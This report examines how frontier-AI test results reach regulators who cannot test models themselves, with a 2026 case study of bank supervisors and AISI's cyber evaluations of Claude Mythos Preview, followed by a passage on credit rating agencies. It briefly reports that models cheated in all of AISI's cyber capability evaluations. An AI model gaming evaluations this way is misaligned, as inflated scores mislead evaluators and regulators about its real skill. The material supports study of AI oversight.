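# How technical findings about frontier AI models reach regulators who cannot test them

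## Regulators, intermediaries and the firms they oversee

Sector regulators are public authorities that each oversee one industry, such as banking, medical devices or nuclear power. More and more of their decisions depend on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A bank supervisor may need to know whether such a model could help an attacker break into a payment system. A medical-device agency may need to know whether a diagnostic product built on another company's language model still works after that company changes the model. Testing a frontier model requires access to it, sometimes before release, as well as engineers who know how to get good work out of it and enough computing power to run it for hours. Most sector regulators have little of any of these, so they usually cannot answer such technical questions on their own.

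Regulators who cannot test frontier AI models depend on other people's tests. A developer, a government testing body or a private reviewer runs the tests and writes up the results. Someone, often not the tester, then turns the write-up into a briefing that a regulator can act on. Financial, medical and nuclear regulators have used versions of this arrangement for decades, and the ways it goes wrong are fairly familiar.

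### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, under stated conditions. The evaluator chooses the tasks, the limit on computing, the number of attempts, and the scaffold, which is the software that lets the model run commands, browse the web or keep notes. Each of these choices can change the same model's score.

Computing makes a surprisingly large difference. Evaluators measure it in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that evaluates models but does not regulate anyone. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, its testers gave models up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a hacking task, and about 8% of the tasks fell only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Success rates climbed by roughly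 the same number of percentage points with every doubling. AISI's own illustration is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is between four and five doublings, so a little over five points each. If a regulator had drawn its line at 20%, the same model would fall on either side of it depending on a setting that, as AISI noted, evaluators do not consistently report. (This is a result about hacking. Work by METR, a research non-profit that also evaluates models, suggests that it may not hold for all software tasks.)

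Scaffolds raise a similar problem. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models on the same assistant tasks in three different scaffolds, on the grounds that a published score mixes what the model can do with what the scaffold lets it do. Careful evaluators therefore tend to present their scores as a minimum, although regulators mostly want to know the most a model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which used a single simple scaffold, calls its results a conservative lower bound.

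A test result also depends on chance and on which version of the model was tested. AISI ran Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that bank supervisors had to respond to in 2026, ten times against a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and it completed the attack three times. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the same model) succeeded six times out of ten. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish these success rates with any confidence. But the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network that no earlier model had completed, so the improvement was probably real, even though the product name stayed the same. An outsider may have no way to notice such a change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) gives an example from Google. Since 8 October 2026, the name gemini-3.7-flash has returned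 a different model, so earlier audit results no longer describe the model behind that name, and neither those results nor the model's responses reveal the switch.

Developers test their own models, with the fullest access and the most obvious interest in the outcome. State testing institutes, such as AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits these two institutes with finding safety problems that developers fixed before launch. Private evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, need the developer's agreement to see anything that the public cannot. According to Brundage and colleagues, they typically work under a one-off contract whose terms outsiders rarely see, and the developer has substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of their work.

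### The regulator-intermediary-target model

The usual model of regulation has two parties, a regulator (R) that makes rules and a target (T), the firm whose conduct or product the regulator is trying to govern. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) adds an intermediary (I) between them. Its RIT model counts as an intermediary any actor that works with a regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect what the target does, such as an accounting firm, a campaign group or another government agency.

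A regulator may bring in an intermediary because it lacks inspectors, laboratories, access to factories, or expertise. Even a regulator that has all of these may use one because firms or the public would put more trust in a finding from an independent body. The intermediary takes over part of the regulator's job. It interprets vague rules for particular firms, monitors whether they comply, and sometimes punishes them, for instance by withdrawing a certificate.

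Regulators pass rules to firms through intermediaries, and information from firms can return the same way. A firm can complain to the regulator directly, or the intermediary can collect what firms tell it, assess it and send the regulator a summary. According to Abbott and colleagues, the summary shields the regulator from direct pressure but also lets the intermediary adjust the message in its own interest. A regulator that sought help because it could not check for itself will have difficulty noticing such changes.

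Much depends on who picks the intermediary and who pays. A regulated firm that does both can shop around for a lenient one, while an intermediary paid by the regulator may lose the independence that made it useful. In *Enriching the RIT framework*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017) stress selection because intermediaries pursue their own goals. These goals need not be corrupt. Inspection firms, for example, prefer checking documents to visiting sites because it is cheaper and easier to do consistently, so they press regulators for rules they can check that way.

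The standard remedy is to have another body check the intermediaries, which creates a chain of oversight. The US Food and Drug Administration, which is short of inspectors, uses independent bodies to accredit the private auditors who monitor food imports. The accreditors may need accreditation too, and the chain has no natural end. Accreditation also does not guarantee much. Accredited private auditors certified the operator of a Karachi factory shortly before a fire there killed more than 250 people in 2012. Extra links can protect the public, because it is harder for a firm to win over both the regulator and the intermediary than just one of them. But if several certifiers compete for the firm's business, it needs to win over only the most pliable one.

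Frontier AI fits this model awkwardly in two ways. First, the basic version begins with a regulator that adopts a rule and then chooses an intermediary to help apply it, whereas an AI evaluator may have started work at the developer's invitation before any rule existed. Second, a bank supervisor's target is the bank, while the developer is the bank's supplier or the maker of a tool that the bank's attackers might use, and the supervisor may have no power over the developer. The model can accommodate these cases, since Abbott and colleagues allow for informal and even tacit arrangements, but the party with the best evidence can be one that the regulator has no authority to question.

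### Four ways the chain fails

Translation loss is the loss of conditions, uncertainty or scope when someone restates a technical finding for another reader. March and Simon (1958), in *Organizations*, a founding text of organisation theory, called the mechanism "uncertainty absorption", in which someone draws an inference from evidence and passes on the inference instead of the evidence. The next reader can no longer judge whether the inference was sound and has to trust whoever made it, which gives that person a good deal of unnoticed influence over the decision. No organisation could function without some uncertainty absorption, since a supervisor's board, for example, cannot read every test log. But in a briefing, a conclusion based on six tasks looks the same as one based on six hundred.

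AISI has stated one of its findings with the conditions attached. Its testers estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solves, with 80% reliability, hacking problems that would take a human expert 16 minutes. The estimate applies when the model runs in AISI's set-up, uses no more than 2.5 million tokens per problem, and faces problems like those in AISI's collection. AISI set the token limit low to keep models comparable over time, knowing that this understates what they can do, and a reader who isn't told about the limit won't learn this. If the 80% is also left out, the reader may compare the 16 minutes with a figure for 50% reliability, which would be longer for the same model.

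A hypothetical case shows how quickly summaries can distort a finding. A state testing institute runs a model ten times against a mock-up of a bank's payment network. The testers give the model initial access, and nobody defends the network. The model reaches the payment system twice. The institute's report gives these conditions and results, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 56% for the success rate. A consultancy summarizes the report in one line for its banking clients, saying that the model succeeds in 20% of attacks on payment networks. A policy officer at the supervisor reads the summary and tells the board that current models fail at such attacks four times out of five.

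The board cannot use the information it has, even though nobody in this case has lied. An attacker can try more than once. At 20% per attempt, and assuming the attempts are independent, ten tries give an 89% chance of at least one success (one minus 0.8 to the tenth power). At the two ends of the institute's interval, the chance would be about 22% or very nearly 100%. However, real banks defend their networks and real attackers have to find their own way in, both of which lower the risk. The board paper might be too reassuring or too alarming, and the details that could help the board tell which are in a document two steps earlier in the chain.

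Public health has the same difficulty. *Lost in Translation*, a 2017 pilot study, examined how scientific uncertainty carries over into World Health Organization policy statements. It started from the observation that researchers knew little about how policy-making bodies handle uncertain or conflicting evidence.

A regulator or intermediary is captured when it comes to serve the regulated firm's interests or adopt its outlook. Material capture comes from money and career incentives, as when an evaluator wants next year's contract or an official wants a job at the firm. A shared outlook can develop without any inducement. Evaluators who trained alongside a developer's staff, use the same tools and read the same papers may come to agree with them, in good faith, about which risks are worth testing and which are far-fetched. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial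 ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from industry. Disclosure works against material capture but does little about a shared outlook. Frontier evaluation seems especially vulnerable to the latter because the field is so small and young.

Abbott and colleagues use "capture" more widely, for any actor in the chain that comes to dominate another. On their account, an intermediary can capture a regulator because it knows more and can steer the rules to create more work for itself. Brundage and many colleagues, including staff of METR and Apollo Research, argue for a mostly private auditing industry under public supervision. The RIT model would predict this argument from people in their position, but it may well be right. They point out that governments struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts, and that private audits without public oversight could become mere show.

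An accountability gap exists when nobody can make anyone in the chain answer for a wrong or missing finding. Long chains create such gaps because each party can say its job was narrower than the public had imagined. The law sometimes leaves these gaps open deliberately. After the accounting scandal at Wirecard, a German payments company, Germany increased what auditors can owe to the company that hired them but gave investors no new right to sue the auditors, as Langenbucher (2026) recounts in *AI Gatekeepers*. The EU's Court of Justice has also confirmed that BaFin, the German financial supervisor, owes no damages for upholding an ill-founded ban on short-selling, because the relevant EU rules exist to keep markets stable and give private parties no right to sue. Auditors' liability is limited partly because auditors who owed compensation to every investor who had relied on them could face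 claims that no insurer would cover. With these limits, however, an investor who relied on a bad audit may find that nobody has to compensate them.

Dependence on developer-supplied evidence means that a regulator, or an intermediary it trusts, works from test results, documents or access that the developer produces or selects. Unlike capture, it does not require anyone to have compromised their judgment. Even an honest evaluator who sees only the model version, the logs and the two weeks of access that the developer offered can report only on that selection. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits partly by how much of this dependence remains. The lowest level, which they equate with the peak of current practice, relies heavily on the company's own information. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company, and they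 judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

The dependence extends to companies that build on somebody else's model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if the underlying model has also been audited. A sector regulator typically has authority over the company but not over the model. Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to a system can make an accurate audit conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and they want each conclusion to lapse automatically once its assumptions no longer hold.

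### Auditors and gatekeepers for AI

Legal scholars have begun to study AI's intermediaries, mostly using theories related to the RIT model. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, examined the auditing provisions of the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act, which oblige online platforms to assess the risks of their services, including the algorithms behind them. Both laws leave the methods largely open. Terzis and colleagues warn that traditional audit firms could respond with standardised procedures, and that subcontracting and tight deadlines could crowd out more ambitious ways of testing algorithms. They also observe that responsibility is dispersed along what they describe as a value chain for compliance, where internal and external checks become hard to tell apart, benchmarks differ and accountability weakens.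 In RIT terms, the accountability gap opens between the intermediaries as they multiply. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on auditing AI systems, contrasts the tightly structured audits in aerospace with AI auditing, which developed without clear mandates and in which practices called audits often lack independent oversight.

Langenbucher starts from gatekeeper theory, which developed around financial markets. A gatekeeper is a private party, above all an auditor, that can stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. Concern for its reputation is supposed to keep the gatekeeper honest, because it has many clients and would lose more by covering for one than that client could pay. The theory has well-known weaknesses, since outsiders may never learn that a gatekeeper failed, and a single large client can come to matter more to the gatekeeper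 than its reputation.

Langenbucher identifies three groups of AI gatekeepers, which differ in how much the risk to their reputation constrains them. Established auditors and law firms have reputations to lose. New specialist firms have technical skill but little reputation at stake, which Langenbucher argues gives them a rational incentive to issue overly positive certificates. Publicly accredited bodies, such as the EU's notified bodies (usually private certifiers that a member state authorises to assess products before sale), answer to a public authority as well as to the market. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield propose "regulatory markets", in which governments would license private regulators similar to this last group.

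Some finance scholars would make gatekeepers strictly liable, meaning liable for errors even when they were not careless. Langenbucher thinks strict liability would fit AI badly. Terms such as "fairness" and "explainability" have no settled definition even among AI researchers, and the public assumes a certificate covers far more than the narrow question the gatekeeper was hired to answer. Gatekeepers who feared lawsuits they could not reasonably defend would check too much, and inefficiently. Langenbucher prefers accreditation and independence rules, along with two layers of disclosure. Gatekeepers would publish their testing methods and standards in aggregate, and issue a compact certificate or score for each client.

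The compact score seems to be the weak point of Langenbucher's proposal. It protects trade secrets and a board can read it, but it is also a very pure form of uncertainty absorption. A supervisor could not learn from methods published in aggregate which model version or token limit lay behind a particular certificate. Langenbucher does address part of the difficulty by proposing bodies inside the client firm, modelled on audit committees, to help developers, lawyers and board members understand one another.

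### What to ask about a finding

The same questions apply to a finding in banking, medicine or nuclear power, though these fields have little in common technically. Who ran the test, who chose the tester, and who paid? Did the finding reach the regulator as raw results, a full report, a summary, a certificate or a single score? What could the regulator check for itself, by repeating part of the test, reading the logs or asking a second tester? The last question is what the regulator did next, because even a complete and timely finding can change nothing.

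## Bank supervisors and Claude Mythos, 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is a language model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but did not release to the public, because it was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Banks depend on a lot of old, interconnected software, and their supervisors began warning them about the model almost immediately. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), helped give the first warnings but still had no access to the model in mid-July.

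### The first warnings

Anthropic made the first claims about Mythos. According to CBS News' *Fed Chair Jerome Powell, Treasury's Bessent and top bank CEOs met*, the company said that the model had uncovered vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers, and that such capabilities would soon spread to others. It gave a limited group of organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to use the model for defence. RTÉ put the group at about 40 technology companies, while CNBC's *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (July 2026) gave Anthropic's figure as roughly 50 organisations. Anthropic named only a handful of them, including the bank JPMorgan Chase.

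On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Fed, met the heads of the largest US banks at the Treasury. They wanted to make sure that banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). One of RTÉ's sources said that Anthropic had briefed senior US officials before the release, and AISI did not publish its test of the model until later in April. So the officials were probably relying largely on the developer's word. (Anthropic was also in discussions with CAISI, which may have formed its own view.)

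Lawyers passed the message on in much the same form. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell wrote that, "as Anthropic has disclosed", Mythos had demonstrated an unprecedented ability to find critical, previously unknown flaws. The firm attributed the claim to Anthropic, which many summaries fail to do. But the word "disclosed" implies that the claim is a fact, so a bank could take a developer's claim about its own product as settled.

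Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), emailed the technology, security and risk chiefs of banks and insurers on 29 April. Reuters later obtained the email through an access-to-information request. Stanciuc (2026), in *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, thought it remarkable that the email named a product, since regulators usually refer only to "emerging technologies". OSFI wrote that models such as Mythos "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation", meaning that a bank has less time to fix a flaw before somebody uses it. Redactions hide part of what OSFI recommended. The warning may well have been right, but AISI's tests measured how often a model succeeds, not how quickly newly found flaws turn into attacks on real companies.

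In Britain, the Bank of England worked partly through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), its joint group with the financial industry, which held a webinar on frontier AI risks on 14 May. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, asked banks about the new threat. A supervisor can learn from such questions how fast a bank patches its systems, but not what Mythos would find in those systems, unless the bank has the model and has already looked.

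### AISI's April evaluation

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes tests that began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI sorts these challenges into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, averaged over five runs of up to 50 million tokens each.

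Capture-the-flag challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attack on a company combines dozens of steps. AISI therefore ran the model through The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which starts with reconnaissance and ends with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take people 20 hours. Mythos Preview, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

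Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. Three of its ten runs finished all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, typically only a little further than the older model got. Most of the gain came from the three complete runs, which are the ones a bank would worry about.

AISI qualified these results by noting that its testers had explicitly told the model to attack and had given it access to the network. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone had gained access to the network. It could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. A large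 bank's systems are presumably well defended, although some of its suppliers and forgotten servers may not be.

Mythos Preview's performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so an attacker with a larger budget would probably do better. The model failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an attack on industrial control equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems.

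At least one journalist reported the main caveat to a wider audience. Quinn opened *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* by reporting that AISI could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. This took one sentence, so writers don't have to omit the caveat just to be brief.

### A stronger version within weeks

By the end of April, AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) wrote on 30 April that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos at finding security flaws, but that OpenAI had already made it generally available. This probably mattered more to banks than any single score, because they could no longer count on Anthropic's restrictions to keep this level of skill away from attackers.

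*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that AISI published its results for the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint on 13 May. The checkpoint finished The Last Ones in six out of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three out of ten. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that Anthropic had also given the checkpoint to its partners. Some organisations were therefore using a stronger model than the one in AISI's April report.

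In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a one-time jump. This was partly because AISI had run out of tasks that were hard enough for them, which also leaves the size of the jump uncertain.

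XBOW, a company that sells offensive security testing, had ten experts test Claude Mythos and found that it missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, or 55% fewer when it could also read the source code. Mythos did less well on tasks that called for judgement, such as deciding whether a command was safe to run. It worked best with access to a running system, because many flaws come from how a system is configured and not from its code. The Decoder quotes XBOW's advice that giving a GPT-5.5 agent more time was often cheaper and at least as good.

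### The UK joint statement

On 15 May, two days after AISI published its retest, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They named no model and gave no source for their claim about what current models can do. They may have relied on AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), private briefings or another source. Comparing the statement with AISI's published results shows how much a bank could learn from the statement alone, but it cannot establish what officials did with the evidence they had.

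| Wording of the FCA joint statement | Nearest results from AISI | What a reader of the statement alone would miss |
|---|---|---|
| "current frontier AI models" | Tests of named models, with Mythos Preview the first to finish The Last Ones | Which models, which versions and when |
| "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve" | 73% success on expert-level challenges, each testing isolated skills | That AISI published no contest between the model and human practitioners |
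| "significantly higher speed, greater scale, and lower cost" | An estimate that people would need 20 hours for The Last Ones | Any figure for the model's own time or cost |
| "if used maliciously" | Testers directed the model and gave it network access | That the model started with access to the network |
| "amplify cyber threats to firms' safety and soundness" | Success on a simulated network without active defenders | That AISI could not say whether the model would beat good defences |
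| "these risks are expected to increase" | Better results with more tokens, and from a newer checkpoint | How fast, and the dependence on the attacker's budget |

The comparison with a skilled practitioner goes furthest beyond AISI's evidence. It has some support, since "practitioner" is the level below "expert" in AISI's ranking of challenges and Mythos Preview did well on the expert ones. But The Last Ones is closer to a whole attack, and even the May checkpoint failed it four times in ten, against a network that nobody was defending. AISI published no success rate for people attempting the same attack, so its results don't show who would do better. XBOW's doubts about cost don't settle the comparison either, because they concern one model against another. A model that is poor value compared with GPT-5.5 could still cost much less than hiring a person for 20 hours.

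The authorities passed on part of the condition about weak defences. They warned that firms which "have underinvested in core cyber security fundamentals" would probably become more exposed, which fits AISI's findings. A bank with poor security would draw the right lesson from this warning, but a bank with good security would not learn that AISI had yet to test a network like its own.

The authorities worded their practical advice more carefully, writing that models can find and help to exploit "a potentially large number of vulnerabilities" across a firm's technology. Anthropic's evidence is consistent with this. Logan Graham, who leads the company's red-teaming (testing by simulated attack) around Project Glasswing, said that partners had found many thousands of vulnerabilities in a few weeks, sometimes double what they would normally find in a year. Graham described their severity as "estimated"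 high or critical, and the figures came from the developer. Still, partners with their own security teams had presumably seen the flaws themselves, which makes this better evidence than a developer's in-house test.

### The case for a blunt message

Supervisors had decent reasons to leave out the detail. They advised firms to fix flaws faster, control access, watch suppliers and open-source software, and prepare to recover from disruption. AISI recommended similar measures in April: regular security updates, robust access controls, secure configuration and comprehensive logging. This advice applies to a bank whether a model beats an undefended network 30% or 60% of the time. The authorities also said in a footnote that they did not intend to introduce new expectations, so the capability claim did not by itself impose a new duty on anyone.

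Details also go out of date quickly. AISI's figure of three in ten described the newest Mythos Preview for about a month. AISI also found that, on cyber tasks, recent open models, whose weights anyone can download, matched closed models that the leading companies had released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, a rough equivalent of April's Mythos Preview would have become available to download sometime between August and November. A statement that went somewhat beyond the public evidence in May might therefore have been about right by the time many banks had finished acting on it.

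Exact figures can also inspire too much confidence. In July AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model cheats when it reaches the goal by a route the testers did not intend, and unless they catch it, its score overstates its skill. A bank that had based its plans on the 73% would have had reason to reconsider that figure.

However, some decisions do depend on the missing conditions. A bank's security chief has to divide a budget between fixing flaws and detecting intruders. AISI's simulation placed no limit on how noisy the model could be, so the results don't show how much good monitoring would help. That is a reason to test the bank's monitoring against an AI attacker before judging it adequate or hopeless. Exaggerating the threat can also do harm, because hurried software fixes can break working systems. The authorities themselves told firms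 to guard against the operational risks of moving faster.

The blunt wording seems defensible in a message for boards, but the missing source is harder to justify. One line naming the tests, model versions and dates would not have weakened the warning, and a bank's security staff could have used it to find the test conditions and notice when the results changed. The authorities wanted boards to have a "sufficient understanding of frontier AI risks", but a board would probably struggle to question its staff about a claim that nobody can trace.

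### Who could get the model

Banks could use Mythos to search their own systems for flaws, and supervisors with access could, in principle, use it to check what banks and developers were telling them. The UK authorities at least had AISI within their own government. In the United States, Michelle Bowman, a vice chair of the Fed, said that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access, according to the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP).

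The Fed had the same problem as those banks. On 15 July its new chair, Kevin Warsh, told the Senate that the Fed was still trying to obtain Mythos and other new models, more than three months after the meeting at the Treasury. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. He was also asking for access on behalf of other institutions, so that they could protect themselves. In *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI*, CNBC reported that it could not establish whether the Fed had since obtained the model, and that the Fed declined to comment.

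The Fed could install security updates and tighten access controls without Mythos, so CNBC seems too pessimistic in doubting that it could even begin to address its vulnerabilities without the model. Access to Mythos would not have been enough for the Fed to evaluate it. AISI had built its simulated networks over several years of work on cyber tests, and the Fed would have needed similar networks and people to run them. But without the model, the Fed could not repeat even a small part of anyone else's test.

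Warsh's remark also raises the question of who was deciding on access. Anthropic decided at first, and in June it added more than 150 organisations in 15 countries to Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5, the same model without the safeguards, for trusted organisations. Three days later the US government barred non-US citizens from using either model, citing national security. Anthropic could not separate US citizens from other users, so it suspended both models for everyone, as AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* recounts. The government allowed some trusted partners back and lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

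A bank using Mythos 5 to look for flaws could therefore lose access to it for reasons unrelated to banking. In July, TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* described a federal initiative called Gold Eagle. An executive order in June had asked developers to give the government early access voluntarily, and TNW judged that Gold Eagle was turning this request into something closer to control over who gets access. If a bank suffered an attack after waiting months for the model, there would be an accountability gap, because Anthropic could point to the government, the government could point to national security, and the Fed had already said that the decision was not its own.

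European authorities had even less access to the model. In May The Decoder reported that Anthropic was apparently blocking access for the EU, while OpenAI had approached the EU about early access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. The ECB could question banks, but the European Commission holds the EU's powers over model developers. After months of talks, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. ENISA does not supervise banks, so any findings would still have had to reach the ECB in a form that bank supervisors could use.

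### Mythos 5.1 and the state testers

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved Glasswing partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first major model to bypass the institute in this way, and that comparable US organisations did get access. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The UK government replied that AISI continued to work closely with industry partners, including Anthropic, and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of its release the previous week.

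The break was sharper because Anthropic had previously worked closely with government researchers. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given them access to its systems at multiple stages of development, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A bank supervisor who relied on AISI would now know less about Mythos 5.1 than about the April model. Any bank among the approved partners could use the new model and might understand it better than its supervisor did.

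Commentators disagreed about whether the problem was this one decision or the whole arrangement. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more such decisions because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. McBride called a British strategy that relies on AISI for more than another two years "unserious".

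Events soon gave McBride's view some support. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), citing Politico, reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

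If that is accurate, the policy might also explain Mythos 5.1, although nobody has confirmed a link. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, which does not fit this explanation unless US testers had finished with Astra first. Alternatively, the policy may have been less consistent than the official suggested.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request, leaving US developers free to give AISI models before release. AISI still had no right to demand a model, so a British bank supervisor's best source of technical advice continued to depend on developers' willingness to share their models and the US government's willingness to let them.

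### What supervisors had done by autumn

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 jurisdictions. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, also governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in a letter that A&O Shearman's *FSB letter to G20 finance ministers on financial stability risks* (2026) dates to 28 August. Bailey called the effect of frontier AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern about the technology. In its press release, the FSB (2026) added that he wanted jurisdictions to support safe and responsible model release and deployment "as a priority".

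Bailey's warning is similar to the UK statement but more guarded. According to the FSB's summary of the letter, frontier AI "may" be able to change how fast, how widely and how cheaply attackers can operate. The Bank of England and its partners had claimed the same three advantages in May, when they wrote that models were "already exceeding" skilled practitioners. Models had improved over the summer, so the softer wording probably does not reflect new evidence that they were less capable. The letter may be more cautious simply because it was written on behalf of many countries' authorities, and all of them had to accept it.

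The letter also asked for something that bank supervisors could not do themselves. They can order a bank to improve its backups, but decisions about releasing a model belong to its developer and, increasingly, the developer's government. Seers reported for Reuters that Bailey had warned that many countries had no systems to manage the deployment of advanced models. The FSB said it was considering what steps it could take within its mandate and expertise.

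In the spring of 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, joined the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in overhauling their guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. The new guidance explicitly excludes generative AI, which produces content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes this exclusion in its account of the OCC's May risk report. In that report, the OCC judged that banks with multifactor authentication and timely software fixes would be better placed to withstand AI-enabled attacks.

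The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI. It issued the framework in a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which takes its title from the Trump administration's name for AI. The OCC disclosed that it had prepared the framework with the help of AI, and that a human had reviewed, edited and approved it. The framework has sixteen components, including cybersecurity, testing, vendor risk and internal audit, and the OCC expects to revise it regularly. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no supervisory expectations for the banks themselves.

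The OCC's most useful idea for regulators who cannot test models is that examiners may classify risk by the possible consequences of a failure, the authority the bank has given the system, and the degree of human oversight, with less weight on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-following program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. An examiner can judge these factors from the bank's own records, without a developer's test results or early access to the model.

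The approach works because a bank chooses what its own systems may do, but it can't control what a criminal does with GPT-5.5. An examiner can still ask what would happen if an attacker got in, and how quickly the bank could recover. But estimating how likely an attack is to succeed requires testing current models against defences like the bank's. In April, AISI listed simulations with active monitoring and real-time incident response as future work.

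## Assessors paid by the firms they assess: credit ratings and an audit trial in Gujarat

Financial supervisors relied on other people's assessments long before Claude Mythos. Supervisors in the United States began doing so in the 1930s, and from the 1970s they let private credit rating agencies judge the risk of many investments. A rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay and publishes the estimate as a letter grade, with AAA ("triple-A") as the safest. Three companies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, hold about 95% of the world market and get most of their income from the borrowers they grade.

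### How a letter became a rule

Supervisors make banks fund part of their assets with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that depositors don't bear the losses when loans go bad. Requiring more capital for riskier assets means someone has to measure the risk. In 2001 US bank regulators relied on rating agencies to do this for securities built from pools of loans. A bank had to hold capital equal to 8% of a security's value multiplied by a weight that depended on its grade, so an examiner could check the amount without looking at the underlying loans. The weight was 20% for the top two grades (AAA and AA), 100% for BBB (the lowest investment grade) and 200% for BB, the grade below. On $100 million of securities, a bank needed $1.6 million of capital at AAA, $8 million at BBB and $16 million at BB.

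Regulators also used credit ratings to restrict what some institutions could buy and to decide how much a borrower had to disclose. According to *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries* (Kruck, 2017), at least eight federal statutes, some fifty federal regulations and more than a hundred state laws and regulations referred to ratings in 2004. Basel II, an international agreement on bank capital from the same year, let banks use outside ratings or, with permission, their own risk models.

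Regulators had practical reasons to rely on credit ratings. Earlier rules had set the same capital requirement for safe and risky loans of the same type, and banks had responded by choosing the risky ones, which earned more. Financial products were also becoming too complicated for supervisors to follow easily, and the rating agencies were already grading them.

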